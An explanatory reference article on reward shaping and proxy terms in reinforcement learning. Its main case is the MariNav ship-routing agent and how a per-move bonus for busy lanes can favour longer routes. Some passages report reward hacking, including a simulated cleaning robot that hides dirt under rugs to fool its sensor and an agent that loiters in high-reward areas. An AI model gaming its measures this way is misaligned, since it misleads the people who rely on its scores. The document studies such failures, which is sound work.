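# Proxy terms in reward shaping: how a soft preference for well-travelled routes can bias a learned agent away from better solutions

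## Task rewards, shaping terms and proxies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training makes the actions that lead to a high total more likely. Designers choose the reward. In addition to rewarding the agent for finishing the task, they often add a small reward for behaviour that they expect to help, such as driving near the centre of a lane or following a route that many others have taken. This practice is called reward shaping. It can let an agent learn a task that it would otherwise never learn, but it can also leave the agent with habits that make it worse at the task, because training raises the sum of the two rewards regardless of which one the increase comes from.

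### A voyage with two routes

Suppose an agent has to steer a ship from one port to another across a chart divided into cells. The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, which here is just the cell the ship is in. An *action* is something the agent can choose to do in that state, such as entering a particular neighbouring cell. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and it can either specify one action or assign a probability to each. An *episode* is one voyage from start to finish.

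Suppose an agent loses 1 point for every move, to account for fuel and time, and earns 10 for reaching port. It can get there in three moves through a quiet channel or in four through a busy shipping lane. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the episode. Designers usually discount later rewards by multiplying each one by a *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1, once for every move before it.

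| Route | Rewards, in order | Return without discounting | Return with a discount factor of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet channel | −1, −1, +9 | 7 | 5.39 |
| Busy lane | −1, −1, −1, +9 | 6 | 3.85 |

The channel scores higher with or without discounting, but discounting widens its lead from 1 point to about 1.5 because the longer route also delays the reward for arriving. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening of a tutorial on reinforcement learning, gives two reasons for discounting: cash now is better than cash later, and without a discount the sum of an endless series of rewards may not be finite. At a common discount factor of 0.99, a reward a hundred moves away still counts for about 37% of its full value.

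Wind or chance may affect the outcome, so training aims for the policy with the highest *expected* return. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used training algorithm, alternates between collecting episodes with the current policy and adjusting that policy to make actions with better results than expected more likely, while limiting the size of each adjustment. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2025) attribute PPO's popularity to its stable updates and simple implementation.

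The *occupancy measure* of a policy describes where the policy goes, apart from what it earns. It records how often, with discounting, the policy takes each action in each state. For the quiet channel, the three moves have occupancies of 1, 0.9 and 0.81, and every other move on the chart has 0. Multiplying each move's occupancy by its reward and adding the results gives the return, 5.39.

### Sparse rewards and what a shaping term adds

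An agent that picks at random among five directions can easily stumble on a three-move route to port, but it has only about one chance in 95 trillion of sailing any particular route of twenty moves. Many routes lead to port, so its odds of getting there are better than that, but on a large chart it can wander for a very long time without receiving the 10 points. The penalty of 1 point per move doesn't guide the agent in the meantime, because the penalty is the same whichever way the ship turns.

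Researchers call such a reward *sparse*. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (Molinghen and Lenaerts, 2025) defines the density of a reward as the share of possible transitions that give more than the ordinary amount, and calls a reward sparse if its density is far below 1 but not zero. In one of the paper's example maps, 3 of 101 transitions give any reward, a density of about 3%. Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025) explain in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* that when the reward is sparse or arrives only after many steps, estimates of how good a policy is become noisy and the training signal is weak. It is also hard to assign credit to individual actions. A single reward at the end of an hour's drive gives little indication of which of several thousand steering movements deserved it.

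A shaping term adds intermediate rewards. Molinghen and Lenaerts tested this in a grid world where several agents must block laser beams for one another before they can reach the exits. Crossing a beam is essential but earns no task reward. Adding a reward for each agent's first crossing of each beam helped the agents learn a good policy much faster. When this reward was delayed by one to four moves, the policies got worse as the delay grew, although the reward density had not changed. A shaping reward therefore seems to help most when it comes right after the step it is meant to encourage. Density alone was a poor guide to difficulty. In the map with 101 transitions, closing off unrewarded moves raised the density, yet random exploration reached the exit less often.

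With a shaping term added, the quantity that training maximises is

J(π) + w × H(π)

where π is the policy, J is its expected return under the task reward, H is its expected return under the shaping term, and w is a weight that the designer sets. Lee and colleagues write the objective in this form. The *task reward* is the reward that measures what the designers want achieved, before anyone adds anything to help learning. The *task optimum* is the policy with the highest J, whatever its H.

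On the small chart, without discounting, the task optimum is the quiet channel. Suppose the shaping term gives a reward of 1, multiplied by its weight, for every move along the busy lane. At a weight of 0.1, the lane scores 6.4 and the channel is still better at 7. At a weight of 0.5, the lane scores 8, and an agent that learns perfectly will take it because the shaping term has changed which policy is best.

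Lee and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that should walk fast. A reward term for human-like walking may help the robot to walk at all, but may then keep it from finding a faster gait that no human uses. The usual remedy is to adjust the term's weight until the results look right, which they note often takes an extensive, resource-intensive search.

### Learning aids and stand-ins

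Designers add shaping terms for two quite different reasons, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

A term added to the task reward may be a learning aid. In that case, the task reward already covers everything that matters, and the added term is there only to help the agent learn to earn it. Once the agent can do so, the term has no further use and should not affect the final policy.

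The term may instead stand in for something valuable that the task reward omits. In the voyage above, the task reward penalizes fuel use and time but not running aground. The risk of grounding is hard to measure, so a designer may reward the agent for using a lane that thousands of ships have used, reasoning that it is probably deep and free of rocks. This bonus is meant to change what the trained agent does, so it has failed if the agent behaves exactly as it would have without it.

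A designer may intend the same bonus as a shaping term, a proxy, or both. For example, in *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning for Data-Driven Maritime Navigation*, Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2025) trained a ship-routing agent with a small bonus for moves that were common in past traffic.

Whether the result is a fault depends on what the designer meant the bonus to do. At a weight of 0.5, the ship takes the busy lane. If the bonus was a learning aid, the agent has learned a worse route and loses a point on every voyage. If the bonus was a proxy for safety, the answer depends on how much expected damage the lane prevents. If that is worth more than a point, the lane is the better route, and the agent trained without the bonus would have been the biased one. But the lane may prevent no damage, and we can't tell from the returns because neither J nor H includes groundings.

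Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, draw a closely related distinction between true reward and shaping reward. They consider a car whose reward includes both the cost of fuel and the avoidance of collisions. They argue that the fuel term differs from a shaping term because the designers care about fuel itself, even though saving it could discourage the car from accelerating out of danger. If the weights are right, giving up a little of one true value for more of another raises the overall total. A shaping reward offers no such assurance, and good optimisation can increase it at the expense of everything the designers wanted. Because the argument depends on the weights being right, it does not apply to a proxy for safety with an arbitrary weight.

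Learning aids and stand-ins therefore need different treatment. A learning aid is part of the training method, so designers can tune its weight to speed up learning, fade it out towards the end, or use potential-based shaping, which leaves the task optimum unchanged. They can then judge the agent by the task reward alone. With a stand-in, which is part of the task statement, the weight expresses how much fuel and time safety is worth. A designer who fades it out, or gives it a form that cannot affect the best policy, removes the safety as well as the bias. Judging the agent by the task reward alone would also be a mistake, because that reward was incomplete without the stand-in. Knox and colleagues draw a similar distinction for trial-and-error design. They accept that designers may adjust a separate shaping reward while watching the agent learn, but object to adjusting the true reward for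 the same purpose, since that changes the problem to suit the solution.

Shaping terms and proxies are often hard to tell apart in published work. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and were confident that 13 of them used shaping. Of the eight they examined in detail, none explicitly separated the shaping reward from the true one, and only two acknowledged shaping. One of those two, on a car-racing game, reported that "the car will always try to remain in the track center". Its reward encouraged this, although the centre is seldom the fastest way round a bend, so a term meant to aid learning seems to have affected the final behaviour. Another paper rewarded the car for keeping its distance from other vehicles. That reward could be a hint about how to drive or a rough measure of safety, and Knox and colleagues concede that the boundary is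 unclear when nobody has stated the true objective.

Inconsistent definitions of shaping add to the confusion. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024) describes shaping as a modification that improves learning "without altering the optimal policy", which would exclude proxies by definition. Knox and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any reward that guides behaviour instead of measuring a desired outcome, and their usage fits what designers do.

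Their advice, which they trace to the standard textbooks, is to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". This is good advice when someone can measure the outcome. Li and colleagues repeat it in their survey and warn that shaping can leave a car stuck in poor behaviour, such as following slow traffic indefinitely. But they also observe that shaping still works in practice, and they favour using it carefully until there is a better method.

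### Proxies, Goodhart's law and reward hacking

A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that designers use in place of the thing that matters. Proxies appear in task rewards as well as in shaping terms. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, suggest a way to find them deliberately. The designer lists the objectives that come to mind and asks why each one is important, until the answers reach what they call fundamental objectives. For example, "avoid traffic" leads to "minimise time", and "drive safely" leads to "minimise collisions". The designer then looks for something measurable. The length of the trip in seconds is very nearly the same thing as the time objective. For collisions, they propose peak acceleration or jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes), which is a much less direct measure because a car can drive smoothly until it hits something.

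The gap between a proxy and what it stands for matters more once an agent starts to optimise the proxy. *Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. For example, smooth driving and safe driving may well go together among ordinary drivers, who have no reason to value smoothness for its own sake, but an agent rewarded for smoothness has a reason to drive smoothly whether or not doing so is safe.

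*Reward hacking*, or specification gaming, means scoring well on the reward as written while doing badly at what the reward was meant to measure. Knox and colleagues dislike both names because these imply the agent is at fault, when it is correctly optimising a flawed function.

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a very small example of a gamed proxy. A simulated robot moves about a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty. The designers want the robot to carry the dirt to a bin. The proxy is a cheap sensor that counts the cells with no visible dirt, including any where a rug covers the dirt. After 500 training episodes, the robot reached a sensor score of 23 out of a possible 24. It had covered two patches of dirt and delivered none to the bin.

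The robot's training reward also included a potential-based shaping term, which rewarded it for getting closer to the next patch of dirt or to the bin. Osei's check suggests that the problem lay in the sensor rather than in this term. Before any training, Osei wrote two policies by hand, one that always hides dirt under rugs and one that always delivers it to the bin, and ran them on 20 random layouts. The hiding policy averaged a sensor score of 24.0 with no deliveries, and the delivering policy averaged 23.9 with 3.6 deliveries. The score barely differed between hiding dirt and delivering it, and removing the shaping term would not have helped the sensor detect dirt under a rug. The trained robot is a single run on a single layout, so it shows that reward hacking can happen but not how often.

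## How past ship traffic becomes a reward

Vaidheeswaran and colleagues trained their agent to route cargo ships and tankers through the Gulf of St. Lawrence, which links the St. Lawrence River in eastern Canada with the Atlantic. They named the training environment MariNav and released its code. Each episode starts with a departure point, a destination and the winds of one day in August 2024. The agent then repeatedly picks a neighbouring patch of water and a speed until it arrives or has used five times as many moves as the shortest path needs. A coastline file keeps the ship off land, but the reward uses no chart of depths or rocks, so the agent learns which water is safe almost entirely from where other ships have gone.

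### From position reports to a graph

Most commercial ships carry a transceiver that broadcasts their position, speed and course through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). Vaidheeswaran and colleagues started with more than 10 million satellite AIS records from the Gulf, covering 2013 to 2024. The reports arrive at irregular intervals, from one minute to more than an hour apart, so the researchers drew a straight line between each consecutive pair and estimated the ship's position along it for every minute. This is harmless when the gap is short, but a ship at 14 knots covers about 26 km in an hour, and a straight line that long may cross water the ship went around.

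They then divided the Gulf into 8,687 hexagons of about 36 square kilometres each, using H3, a public indexing system from Uber. The centres of neighbouring hexagons are roughly 6.5 km apart. Hexagons suit routing because a move to any of the six neighbours covers about the same distance, whereas diagonal moves on a square grid are longer than the others.

On this grid a ship's track becomes a list of cells, and each passage from one cell to the next is a transition. The graph has a node for every cell and an edge between neighbouring cells, with data from all cargo and tanker traffic in 2024. The method follows Spadon, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Maritime Transportation Behavior Using AIS Trajectories and Markovian Processes*, a study of traffic in the same Gulf by an overlapping group. They model traffic as a Markov chain, which means that the chance of entering a given cell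 next depends only on the current cell. If p(i, j) is the share of departures from cell i that go to cell j, the weight of the edge between the two is

edge weight = ½ × [p(i, j) + p(j, i)]

Vaidheeswaran and colleagues also describe their edge weight as the average of the normalised transition frequencies in both directions. Because the two directions share one weight, an agent earns the same bonus for sailing against the usual flow as for sailing with it.

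### The six reward terms

The reward for each move is the sum of six terms. The ranges below follow from the formulas, with the ship's speed in knots.

| Term | Formula | Value per move |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | 2 × (reduction in shortest-path distance to the goal, in cells) | −2, 0 or 2 |
| Frequency | clip(log(1 + edge weight)/5, 0, 0.5) | 0 to 0.139, or 0 to 0.5, depending on what the weight is |
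| Wind | −1 if the wind exceeds 10 m/s, otherwise 0 | −1 or 0 |
| Fuel | −0.001 × fuel use | about −0.03 to −1.1 |
| Travel time | −0.001 × travel time | about −0.9 at 14 knots if the unit is seconds, −0.015 if it is minutes |
| Base | −1 | −1 |

"Clip" means that values below 0 become 0 and values above 0.5 become 0.5. Fuel use is 0.05 × speed³ × drag + 0.02 × wind speed, where drag is 1 + 0.5 × (1 − cos(heading − wind direction)) and ranges from 1 to 2. The agent can choose 8, 11, 14, 18 or 22 knots, and because speed is cubed, going from 8 to 22 multiplies the fuel penalty by about 20. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues don't state the unit of travel time. Depending on the unit, the time penalty per move could be 0.015, which is smaller than most frequency bonuses, or 0.9, which is larger than any of them.

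For example, a ship might move one cell closer to port at 14 knots, in a light wind and with the lowest drag, along an edge with a weight of 0.5. It would earn 2 for progress and 0.081 for frequency, and lose 1 for the move and 0.137 for fuel. The total is about 0.94 before the time penalty, and progress accounts for almost all of the positive reward.

Without discounting, the progress term cannot favour one completed route over another. A ship that moves a cell away from port loses 2 and gets the 2 back when it returns, so the progress rewards for every completed voyage add up to twice the starting distance. The progress term does make the port easier to find. The frequency term can favour some completed routes over others because its total depends on which edges the ship uses and how many.

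The researchers then multiply the whole sum by a reference distance and divide it by the length of the task, so that returns from long and short voyages are comparable. This scales all six terms equally, so their balance within a voyage stays the same. If an agent without an action mask attempts an impossible move, the episode ends with a penalty of 1,900, which they do not rescale.

The agent receives only eight numbers as input: its latitude and longitude, its speed, the wind direction, and the coordinates of the start and the goal. It doesn't receive the edge weights, so it has to learn from its rewards where ship traffic is heavy. It doesn't receive the wind speed either, although the wind penalty depends on it. The agent can learn which places tend to be windy in August, but it can't tell directly whether today's wind is over the limit.

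Vaidheeswaran and colleagues concede that the frequency term can be suboptimal, since "less-visited states may yield better solutions". They defend it as a "soft preference" that does not dominate the reward, reasoning that a cell many vessels have crossed is probably safe to enter.

This is an argument for a proxy. Elsewhere, however, they write that the agent's true objective is to minimise the penalty terms, which would make the penalties the task reward and the frequency term only a learning aid. The two accounts are hard to reconcile because none of the penalties covers running aground or hitting another ship. If the penalties are the whole objective, that objective leaves out the safety that justifies the frequency term.

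### Is the edge weight a probability or a count?

The size of the frequency term depends on what the edge weight is. Under the written definition, the edge weight is an average of two probabilities, so it can't exceed 1. The logarithm is probably natural, because the paper marks base-10 logarithms explicitly. If so, the term is at most log(2)/5, or about 0.139, and never reaches the cap of 0.5.

Even a bonus of 0.139 is hard to reach. Suppose ships travel along a single line of cells and a share q of them head east. Then a share q of the departures from each cell go east, and a share 1 − q of the departures from its eastern neighbour go back west. These shares average to a weight of 0.5 for any q, which gives a bonus of 0.081. Higher weights occur mainly at dead ends, such as the head of an inlet, where ships leave the way they came in.

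If the weight is instead the raw number of crossings, the cap matters a great deal, because the bonus reaches it at only twelve crossings. Eleven crossings give a bonus of 0.497. The table compares three made-up edges under the two interpretations, counting crossings in both directions.

| Edge | Bonus if the weight is a probability | Bonus if the weight is a count |
|---|---|---|
| A track that one ship has used once | 0.081 | 0.139 |
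| A single-file lane with 5,000 crossings | 0.081 | 0.5 |
| An edge with 5,000 crossings in open water, where ships leave each cell by four exits equally often | 0.045 | 0.5 |

The weight is a probability, so it measures how usual each exit from a cell is, not how many ships use the cell. The lone ship's track therefore earns as much as the lane with 5,000 crossings, and more than the equally busy edge in open water, where the traffic fans out. This fits the safety argument badly, because that argument depends on the number of ships, and a single ship may have been lucky or had a shallow draught. The probability makes more sense as a learning aid, since the usual exit is a fair hint about which way to go when the agent knows nothing else.

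Spadon and colleagues had already defined a measure closer to the stated purpose, the "mobility magnitude" of a cell, which is the total number of departures from it. They use it to identify ports and shipping lanes. A bonus based on that number would at least distinguish a main lane from the path of one stray vessel.

The released agent may have used counts. A designer has little reason to cap a quantity at 0.5 if it can never pass 0.139, and log(1 + x) is a common way to compress counts that range from one to many thousands. The paper's list of symbols also includes a transition count next to the transition probability, although none of its formulas uses the count. However, the paper explicitly defines the weight as a probability. The published description doesn't resolve this conflict, though the MariNav code may show which quantity it stores.

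The count would suit the safety argument better. But because the graph covers a single year, an edge that ships crossed once a month would earn as much as the busiest lane in the Gulf. The bonus would only separate nearly unused water from everything else, which is defensible if a dozen safe passages are already decent evidence of safety. It would also be far larger, offsetting half of the base penalty for every move at 0.5, compared with at most 14% if the weight is a probability. The claim that the term "does not dominate" is therefore much easier to accept for the probability, which has the weaker safety rationale. Even a term that is small on each move can decide between two routes that score nearly the same on everything else.

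### The action mask is a hard preference

In MariNav, past traffic shapes the agent's choices through an action mask as well as the frequency term. The mask gives forbidden actions a probability of zero before the agent picks one. The ship may move only along edges of the graph and may not go straight back to the cell it just left. If the starting cell has six neighbours, the mask also blocks the exit with the lowest edge weight, to steer exploration away from what the researchers call the least promising neighbour.

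A bonus lets the agent choose an unpopular move if the move is good enough in other respects, whereas a mask can rule the move out entirely. On the first move of a voyage from open water, the mask blocks the least-used exit even if it points straight at the destination.

How much water the mask closes off depends on which edges the graph contains, and the description is ambiguous here too. Spadon and colleagues found that vessels of all types made transitions in only about 17% of the Gulf's cells in 2020 and 20% in 2022. If MariNav's graph has edges only where a cargo ship or tanker crossed in 2024, the agent cannot enter most of the Gulf, and no change to the reward could lead it to a route that nobody used that year. But Vaidheeswaran and colleagues also write that a single edge connects any two adjacent cells. If that is literally true, the mask excludes little apart from land, backtracking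 and that one exit at the start. They repeatedly call the graph a traffic graph, which suggests, but does not prove, that the stricter version is correct.

The progress term also uses shortest-path distances from the same graph. If the graph contains only edges that ships have already used, the term measures progress along those edges, and setting the frequency term to zero would leave most of the preference for previously travelled routes in place.

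### What the agents scored

The researchers trained nine variants of the agent for ten million steps each, with three random seeds, and reported the mean return over the last 100 episodes. PPO with the action mask did best, with a mean return of 68.03 and a standard deviation of 2.45. Adding the eight most recent observations to the agent's input did not improve the return, which was 60.94.

Without the mask, PPO scored −1,556.56, which shows that the agent kept attempting impossible moves. Each such move carries a penalty of 1,900 and ends the voyage. We can infer little from the score about the quality of the routes the agent would otherwise have chosen, and nothing about whether masking rarely used water, as opposed to land, was a good idea.

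A masked agent trained without positive rewards scored −1,295.14, which is the result that bears most directly on shaping. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues conclude that the agent makes little meaningful progress without the shaping rewards from the graph, and they kept those rewards in all later experiments. Their conclusion is reasonable for the shaping rewards as a group, because MariNav gives no reward for arriving. With only penalties, the sole benefit of reaching port is that the penalties stop, and an agent can't discover this until it gets there.

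But this experiment removed the progress term and the frequency term at once. Progress is worth 2 for each cell gained, while the frequency bonus is at most 0.139 or 0.5, and only progress depends on where the destination is. Removing the progress term therefore probably caused most of the effect. Nobody trained an agent with only the frequency term removed, so the results don't show how much that term helped learning or whether it changed the final routes.

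The scoring of this comparison is also unclear. According to the text, the researchers evaluated both agents after removing the penalty terms, but a score of −1,295 is hard to explain without penalties, so they probably meant the positive terms. A separate chart shows learning curves for the variants on the penalties alone, which is closer to a test on the task reward. That chart cannot isolate the effect of the frequency term either, because no variant in it lacks only that term.

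Another variant added a reward for novelty using random network distillation, which rewards the agent for reaching situations where a second network predicts poorly, as it tends to in unfamiliar ones. This works against a bonus for familiar routes. The masked agent's mean return fell to −6.97, with a standard deviation of about 101, so the runs varied widely. The researchers suspect that the novelty reward interfered. With three runs and no version that had the novelty reward but not the frequency term, it is impossible to tell whether the two bonuses conflicted or the novelty reward was too large.

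### Comparison with other ways of choosing a route

Vaidheeswaran and colleagues also compared the trained agent on six routes with the tracks of real ships, a greedy method that always takes the move that most reduces the distance to port, and two standard algorithms for finding the lowest-weight path through a graph, Dijkstra's algorithm and A*. The agent had the highest average return, followed by Dijkstra's algorithm and A*, then the greedy method, then the real ships.

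All of these returns include the shaping terms. The agent had trained for millions of steps on this score, while Dijkstra and A* minimised travel time plus a "reliability penalty" based on traffic frequency. They also had to use the average historical speed on each edge, whereas the agent could choose its own speed and save fuel. Part of its lead may come from these differences rather than a better path. Dijkstra and A* also prefer busy edges, so their scores don't measure how much that preference worsens a route. A planner that minimised only the penalties in the agent's reward, with the same choice of speeds, would have been a more informative comparison.

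The strangest result is that the real ships score worst, even though the frequency term rewards the agent for going where ships have gone, on the assumption that their captains chose good routes. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues explain that the low score doesn't reflect poor decisions, because the ships had to account for things the reward leaves out, such as regulations, operational constraints and the needs of their cargo. That is plausible, but it also means that a higher return than a real ship's is weak evidence of a better route.

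Three of the six test routes were also training routes, and the other three were chosen to lie near them. All six were in one region, with winds from one month. The researchers list several of these limits. They recommend testing in other regions and seasons, and measuring fuel consumption, arrival times and similarity to real routes in addition to return. They also suggest replacing the hand-made reward with potential-based shaping or a reward learned from data.

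The group later tried learning the reward. *Does Latent Context Help?* (Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues, 2026) applied inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour, to 3,186 Arctic voyages by 202 vessels. The simplest reward they learned was a weighted sum of features such as ice, waves and position relative to the goal. Of the rewards they tested for route realism, it produced the most realistic complete routes. But when they trained a new agent on it, the share of voyages that reached their destination peaked at 38.5% and then fell to 17.5%, as the agent learned to loiter in high-reward areas. MariNav's reward avoids this particular failure because a ship going in circles makes no net progress and loses at least 1 per move, while the frequency bonus is never more than 0.5.

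## How a small bonus per step changes which route is best

Vaidheeswaran and colleagues call MariNav's frequency term a soft preference because it is small on any single move, but the agent chooses between whole routes. Progress, the largest term, adds up to the same total on every completed route, while the ship can collect the frequency bonus again on every move.

The calculations below, including the detour ratio, are original to this reference. They apply MariNav's published formulas to made-up voyages, so they show which routes the reward favours, but not which ones the trained agent took.

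### The detour ratio

Take only the progress, base and frequency terms, and leave out discounting. Let D be the smallest number of moves that can bring the ship to port, and L the number of moves on the route it actually takes. Then

return = 2D − L + (sum of bonuses)

The 2D comes from the progress term and the −L from the base penalty. Since D is the same for every route, their ranking depends only on length and bonuses.

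Now suppose that each move on a busy route earns a bonus f and that moves on a little-used route earn nothing. A move costs 1 − f on the busy route and 1 on the other. The busy route scores higher as long as the number of times longer it is stays below

detour ratio = 1/(1 − f)

With the bonus at MariNav's cap of 0.5, the detour ratio is 2.0, so a busy route can be almost twice as long as a quiet one and still score higher. If the edge weight is a probability, the bonus is at most 0.139 and the ratio at most about 1.16. An ordinary single-file lane has a bonus of 0.081 and a ratio of about 1.09.

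Of the three terms, only the base penalty makes a long route worse than a short one, and a bonus of 0.5 cancels half of it.

A progress reward depends only on the ship's distance from port before and after a move, whereas the bonus depends on the move itself. Kwon, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning*, draw the same distinction for small language models that learn from a larger teacher model. If the extra reward is the change in the teacher's estimate of how promising the text so far is, it cancels over a whole response and does not change the best policy. If it is the logarithm of the probability that the teacher would choose a particular word, it does not cancel and may change the best policy. MariNav's bonus is close to the second kind, with past traffic as the teacher. If the traffic term is read as a probability, the bonus is a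 logarithm of one plus the chance that a ship makes a given move.

The detour ratio also limits how long a route the bonus can favour. If no move earns a bonus of more than c, the best-scoring route, of length L′, has a total penalty of at least L′ × (1 − c) after bonuses. This penalty can't exceed the shortest route's penalty, which is at most the shortest route's length. So L′ is at most 1/(1 − c) times the length of the shortest route, however the traffic is laid out.

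Robot planners can make the same trade deliberately. *E-Graphs* (Phillips, Cohen and colleagues, 2012) describes a planner that stores the paths it has found and favours reusing them. When it estimates the cost of reaching the goal, it multiplies the estimate for travel off those paths by a factor the designer picks. With a factor of 10, it will go a long way round to stay on a stored path. Phillips and colleagues prove that the final path costs at most the cost of the best path multiplied by this factor and by a second one, which controls how greedily the planner searches. In a simulated warehouse they set the factors to 10 and 2, which guaranteed a path costing at most 20 times the optimum. The planner was on average at least 16 times faster than a standard search with the same guarantee, but its paths cost roughly 1.6 times as much. The designers chose the detour factor knowing what it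 guaranteed, whereas the corresponding number in MariNav is a by-product of a logarithm, a division by 5 and a cap.

The ratio of 2.0 assumes that the quiet route earns no bonus at all. If its moves earn a smaller bonus, the detour ratio becomes

(1 − quiet bonus)/(1 − busy bonus)

If the action mask confines the ship to edges that at least one vessel used in 2024, even a single crossing earns 0.139 on the count reading, and the highest possible ratio falls from 2.0 to about 1.72. On the probability reading, the bias can favour the less-travelled route. A lone ship's track earns 0.081 per move, while a busy edge in open water earns 0.045, so the lone track could be about 4% longer and still score higher.

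### A direct route against a busy one

Suppose a port is 20 moves away by a direct route that earns no bonus. A shipping lane also leads there, but it starts with 10 sideways moves that bring the ship no closer, so it takes 30 moves.

| | Direct route | Busy lane, bonus 0.5 | Busy lane, bonus 0.139 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Progress | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Base penalty | −20 | −30 | −30 |
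| Frequency bonus | 0 | 15 | 4.2 |
| Return without discounting | 20 | 25 | 14.2 |
| Return with a discount factor of 0.99 | 18.2 | 19.9 | 10.5 |

The lane is 1.5 times as long as the direct route, so it becomes the better route when the detour ratio passes 1.5, at a bonus of one third per step. The direct route is therefore clearly better at a bonus of 0.139. At 0.5 the lane is better, and the ship makes 50% more moves than it needs to.

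MariNav trains with a discount factor of 0.99, which weakens the bias in this example. Because the ten sideways moves come first, they delay all the progress rewards and reduce the lane's lead from 5 points to 1.7. The lane then wins only if the bonus exceeds about 0.43. If these moves came halfway through the voyage, they would delay only half the progress rewards, and the lane would score 21.7 at a bonus of 0.5.

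With discounting, the detour ratio therefore depends on when the detour comes and how long the direct route is. Against a 20-move direct route, a lane with a bonus of 0.5 can include up to 19 sideways moves without discounting and still score higher. With discounting, it can include 12 if they come at the start or 16 if they come halfway. Discounting reduces the allowable detour more on long voyages. If the direct route takes 100 moves, the lane can include up to 99 sideways moves without discounting, but only 24 with discounting if they come at the start.

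Comparing two returns by hand like this takes a few minutes and no training, and it can expose serious mistakes. Knox and colleagues did it for nine published reward functions for self-driving cars. Under seven of them, a drive that crashed halfway to its destination had a higher return than staying parked. They then calculated how often a car would have to crash for driving to have the same return as staying parked. For all nine functions, that crash rate was at least as high as their rough estimate for drunk American 16- and 17-year-olds, although one function was written for a racing game, where a crash hurts nobody.

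Knox and colleagues call such a break-even value an *indifference point*. The detour ratio is an indifference point for distance, and it measures how much extra distance the agent will accept in exchange for whatever the bonus stands for. In the example, an agent that takes the lane gives up 10 undiscounted points. If running aground is as bad as 10,000 extra moves, the added safety justifies that loss only if the risk of grounding is at least one in a thousand higher on the direct route than in the lane. A mariner could have an opinion about whether that difference is realistic, but would find it harder to judge a weight of 0.5.

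Whatever its size, a bonus per move is an odd way to reward safety. A ship earns twice the bonus on a busy lane of 60 moves as on one of 30, but the longer lane isn't twice as safe. If anything, it is less safe, because the ship spends longer at sea and has more chances to hit something.

### Fuel, time and wind

MariNav's three other penalties each reduce the detour ratio by lowering the reward for every extra move. If they subtract a total of k from the reward for every move on both routes, the ratio becomes (1 + k)/(1 + k − f).

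At 14 knots and the lowest drag, the fuel penalty is about 0.137 per move. This is almost exactly the largest bonus on the probability reading, so the frequency term can cancel the whole penalty. At the cap of 0.5, the bonus is more than three and a half times the penalty. An agent that optimises this reward perfectly would burn extra fuel to stay in a lane, although one purpose of the penalties is to save fuel.

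| Costs per move in addition to the base penalty | Detour ratio, bonus 0.139 | Detour ratio, bonus 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.16 | 2.00 |
| Fuel at 14 knots | 1.14 | 1.78 |
| Fuel, and travel time in seconds | 1.07 | 1.32 |
| Fuel, and wind above 10 m/s on both routes | 1.07 | 1.31 |

Fuel makes little difference. It lowers the direct route in the example from 20 points to 17.3 and the lane, at a bonus of 0.5, from 25 to 20.9, so the lane still scores higher. The time penalty would reverse this result if MariNav measures travel time in seconds, but not if it uses minutes, so the unstated unit determines whether the agent should take a 50% detour.

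Wind can outweigh the bonus when only one route is windy. A windy move in the lane carries a penalty of at least 1.5 even with the full bonus, while the penalty for a calm move elsewhere is 1. In this respect, Vaidheeswaran and colleagues are right that the frequency term doesn't dominate. It has the most influence when the routes differ mainly in length and traffic.

### How much task return the bonus can cost

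The detour ratio applies to a ship that pays a fixed cost per move. A weaker result holds for any task with a discounted reward. If the bonus on every move lies between 0 and c, then an agent that perfectly optimises the combined reward loses at most

c/(1 − discount factor)

of task return. Here task return means everything except the bonus, so the progress term counts towards it. Write J for a policy's expected task return and B for its expected total bonus, with the weight already included. Let π\* be the task optimum and π′ the policy with the highest combined return. The proof takes three lines:

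1. J(π′) + B(π′) ≥ J(π\*) + B(π\*), because π′ has the highest combined return.
2. Rearranging gives J(π\*) − J(π′) ≤ B(π′) − B(π\*).
3. B(π′) is at most c/(1 − discount factor) and B(π\*) is at least 0, so the loss on the left is at most c/(1 − discount factor).

The third line uses the standard fact that no policy can collect more than 100c at a discount factor of 0.99. An agent that received c on every move forever would collect c + 0.99c + 0.99²c and so on, which adds up to 100c. Stanford's *CS234* (2022), a set of worked problems from a reinforcement learning course, gives a short proof.

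*The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs* (2024) uses this kind of guarantee in practice. One version of its method adds a tiny random amount to every reward so that the best policy is clearly better than the others and a computer can find it exactly. The added amounts are small enough that the best policy for the altered rewards is still close to the best for the original ones. A bonus causes no trouble if it is tiny compared with 1 − discount factor, which is 0.01 when the discount factor is 0.99, but MariNav's bonus is not that small.

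With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is 50 for c = 0.5 and 13.9 for c = 0.139. Since the direct route in the example earns only 18.2 with discounting, a guarantee that the agent will lose no more than 50 is nearly useless. The agent actually loses 11.3 points of discounted task return by taking the lane.

The bound is loose because it assumes that the biased agent earns the full bonus on every move forever and the task optimum never earns any. In fact, voyages end when the ship arrives, and MariNav cuts off any voyage that takes five times as many moves as the shortest path. If the shortest path is 20 moves, this cutoff limits the total bonus to 31.7. A ship that completes the lane in 30 moves collects only 13.0, which is close to the real loss. The bound also does not depend on whether the bonus changes the route. At 0.139 the agent still takes the direct route, so it loses nothing.

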